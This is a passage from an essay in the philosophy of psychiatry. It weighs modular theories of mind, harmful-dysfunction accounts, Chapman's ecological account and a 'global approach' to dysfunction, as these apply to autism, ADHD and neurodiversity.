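Suppose that 20 people each solve ten problems about finding their way through a town. Ten people rely on landmarks and ten on a mental map, and both groups get an average of eight right. From these scores alone, researchers could not tell that the groups use different methods, and they might conclude that everyone has the same ability. If they then hid the landmarks, the first group's average might fall to four while the second group's stayed at eight, which would reveal the difference in method.

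Without such tests, a researcher could explain any awkward result by proposing another method. The tests would also be useful to modularists, because changes to the task revealed the unusual way people with Williams syndrome recognize faces.

Manalili and colleagues also recommend rejecting theories that frame neurodivergence as inherently disordered. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to test for deficits, since a fair test might find one. The two recommendations are compatible if the first only means that researchers should not start by assuming a disorder, but then researchers should not start by assuming a harmless difference either. For example, Manalili and colleagues cite the double empathy problem in support of difference, but the larger experiment on passing information along a chain did not find the mismatch that the double empathy problem predicts.

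### Dysfunction and harm

Philosophers of psychiatry usually define a mental disorder as a dysfunction that causes harm. The two best-known accounts of dysfunction are Christopher Boorse's and Jerome Wakefield's. Boorse considers a mental process dysfunctional if it contributes much less to survival and reproduction than is typical for people of the same age and sex. Wakefield considers it dysfunctional if it fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do.

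Both accounts have trouble with minority ways of thinking. Boorse has to explain why people should be compared with others of their age and sex but not, say, with others who are autistic. Wakefield has to know what natural selection shaped a mental process to do, often with little direct evidence.

Harm also varies a great deal within a single diagnosis. In *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, Hughes takes the central claim of the neurodiversity view to be that autism is not a disorder, because it isn't intrinsically harmful. This differs from claiming that autism is valuable, natural or normal. A condition could be harmless without being valuable, and many natural things are harmful.

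Wakefield and two colleagues argued in 2020 that autism is generally a disorder, though its milder forms may not be. Bošnjak (2023), in *Is Autism a Mental Disorder According to the Harmful Dysfunction View?*, finds most of their case plausible but would judge the milder forms person by person, according to the harm involved. Baron-Cohen argues in *The concept of neurodiversity is dividing the autism community*, published in Scientific American, that autism is varied enough for both the medical and neurodiversity views to have a place. This seems right, because an autistic person who never learns to speak and an autistic professor of mathematics may need very different things, and one verdict on "autism" is unlikely to suit both.

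### Chapman's ecological account

In 2021, the philosopher Robert Chapman proposed an account of mental function based on ecology. Ecologists often describe a species' function by how it helps an ecosystem last. Earthworms in a forest, for instance, have the function of loosening the soil, regardless of what natural selection shaped them to do. Chapman similarly counts a mental trait as contributing to a function if it tends to help a person or group persist.

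A trait may help the person who has it, as when close attention to detail makes an autistic person good at a job. It may also help a group. Someone less sensitive to social pressure might object to a bad plan that everyone else has accepted, even if the same trait makes it hard to keep friends. Some benefits come from the mixture of people rather than from any one person, just as genetic variety helps a species survive a new virus.

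Chapman sees dysfunction as a clash between a trait and the person's or group's ability to persist, and it depends on the circumstances. A psychiatrist can therefore try to change the person, the surroundings or both. Chapman allows some exceptions, and describes anencephaly, in which a baby is born without most of its brain, as inherently dysfunctional.

Chapman cites some evidence that varied groups do better. In these studies, differences in thinking style were associated with more creativity on company boards and better performance in teams. One study found that moderate variety was best, and that too much made it harder for people to communicate. This is only indirect support, because teams whose members think in different styles may contain no neurodivergent people.

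*A critique of Robert Chapman’s social-ecological relational functional analysis of mental functioning* objects that the account has trouble determining what is a function and is too arbitrary for use in psychiatry. Suppose severe anxiety keeps a woman awake every night, and her village is safer because she notices fires. Her anxiety is functional for the village and dysfunctional for her. Chapman's account describes the situation well, but it does not determine whether a doctor should treat the anxiety or whether the village should hire a watchman. Those decisions have to depend on something other than function, presumably what the woman wants.

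An account based on contributions could also seem to value people for their usefulness. Chapman rejects this and holds that people have equal rights and worth whatever they contribute. A contributor to Boston Review's *The limits of self advocacy* similarly wants to reject the view that autism is a deficiency without presenting it as a special talent, because everyone depends on other people.

### The global approach

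Wajnerman Paz and Fuentes, in *A Global Approach to Cognitive Dysfunction as a Framework for Neurodivergence*, think that the neurodiversity view does not yet explain how to tell pathology from harmless difference. They start from the function of a single ability. Spatial memory, for example, has the function of helping people find their way, because this sometimes helps them to get food or reach safety. They then propose that an ability is dysfunctional only if it meets two conditions:

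- It does not perform its function often enough in the situations that call for it.
- There is no wider arrangement, within the person or the group, in which its reduced performance makes a real contribution to success in some range of situations.

In autism, they suppose, many people are worse at combining different kinds of information quickly but better at noticing fine detail. The weakness makes conversation harder, while the strength helps with long tasks that require precision, such as keeping watch. They suggest that ADHD also involves a trade-off, with less steady concentration but more readiness to explore, which helps when food or opportunities are scattered and change quickly. On this view, neither condition necessarily involves a dysfunction, even when it causes harm.

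The approach keeps more of the ordinary idea of dysfunction than Chapman's does, because an ability can fail the test in its own right. But the second condition is so demanding that hardly anything would count as dysfunctional. If a stroke left someone unable to recognize faces, they might hand out their group's shared food more fairly than anyone else, because they couldn't pick out their relatives. Their reduced ability would then contribute to the group's success, so the criterion would imply that the stroke had caused no dysfunction.

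Wajnerman Paz and Fuentes use somewhat different conditions in discussing their examples. They say weak global processing is not dysfunctional if situations that favor attention to detail are equally common, which is stricter than requiring "some range of situations." They also say it is not dysfunctional if other members of the community can make up for it. A person could then acquire a dysfunction by moving to a town where nobody helped, without any change in their brain. Chapman could accept this result, but it is awkward for an account that is supposed to identify which cognitive abilities are themselves dysfunctional.

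Both accounts draw on evolution or ecology without treating every departure from the usual design as a defect. In *Changing perspectives on autism*, Hunt (2024) similarly sees evolutionary psychiatry and neurodiversity as complementary, because both lead researchers to reconsider which conditions are pathologies.

### Diversity and human nature

Evolutionary psychologists often assume that everyone has the same mental architecture, apart from some differences between the sexes. The philosopher Letitia Meynell objects that if certain modules are essential to human nature, people who lack one of them do not have a fully human nature.

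Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, describe a more flexible view that distinguishes universal types from individual tokens. The ability to acquire language is a type that all people share, and speaking Japanese is a token of it that depends on experience. Modules form in each child as genes interact with the environment, so they need not develop identically. The view explains differences between a child in Osaka and a child in Lima well. It is less helpful for someone whose mechanism is itself unusual, because it still needs to explain whether that person has a different token of the shared type or a different type.

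Brigandt sets two minimum conditions for a concept of human nature, without defending any particular one. It should cover the full variety of human beings, and it should not imply that some ways of being human are normal and others inferior. One account that Brigandt thinks meets both conditions is the philosopher Grant Ramsey's. For Ramsey, human nature is the pattern across all the possible lives of people now living, including which traits tend to lead to which others. This pattern would include the fact that deaf children usually sign fluently if adults sign to them from birth and often don't if nobody does.

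Ramsey's account reconciles diversity with a shared nature by making the diversity part of that nature. The philosopher Stephen Downes doubts that such a concept explains anything, and he seems to be right. The pattern it describes would be much the same whether or not minds contained modules, so theories such as Fodor's would still have to explain it. For the same reason, modularists can accept Ramsey's account. They can say that many people share certain specialized systems, that these systems vary, and that some people have different ones. Fodor, however, would then have to give up his idea of a fixed human nature.

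### Modules in psychiatry

Modules may still be useful for describing how people differ. Ilie and Jaeggi use the word in the functional sense of evolutionary psychology, and argue that psychiatrists could classify conditions by the modules they affect. Their evidence includes double dissociations. One patient, RV, could see objects but had trouble reaching for them accurately, while another, DF, could grasp objects that she could not recognize. After a stroke, a third patient, RS, had much more trouble with knowledge about fruits and vegetables than about animals or tools.

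Such a classification might explain why different conditions share symptoms. If one condition affects modules A, B and C, and another affects C, D and E, people with either condition will have the difficulties that come from C. Ilie and Jaeggi suggest that this is why social difficulties occur in autism, schizophrenia, depression, social anxiety and several other conditions, all of which they link to problems with theory of mind.

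This is a reasonable hypothesis, but low scores on theory-of-mind tests can have several causes, so they do not show that these conditions affect the same module. Shared genes could also produce shared symptoms.

Ilie and Jaeggi acknowledge that researchers have not solved the "grain problem," the question of how finely to divide the mind. Recognizing a face, reading its expression and following its gaze could be the work of one module or three. If researchers can add a module whenever they find a new pattern of symptoms, the classification will fit every patient but explain very little. Dissociations limit this freedom somewhat, because a proposed division should predict which abilities can fail separately.

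They also repeat the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's warning against "tacit creationism," the habit of thinking about bodies as if an engineer had designed them. *Tacit Creationism Encourages Oversimplified Views of Functions and Dysfunctions* (2025) argues that comparing the brain to a machine leads researchers to expect a broken part behind each disorder. Modularists do not have to expect this, because a condition might come from many small differences in several specialized systems, or from unusual connections between systems that each work well.

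A claim about the structure of someone's mind implies nothing about their worth. Saying that someone's system for faces compares single features is no more a judgment of the person than stating their blood type. But people do draw such conclusions. Brigandt cites research in which members of the public viewed people with mental health problems more negatively when they attributed the problems to biology rather than to life circumstances. Researchers can make this less likely by reporting that a person "compares individual features" rather than "has an impaired face module." The first description is also more informative because it specifies what the person does.
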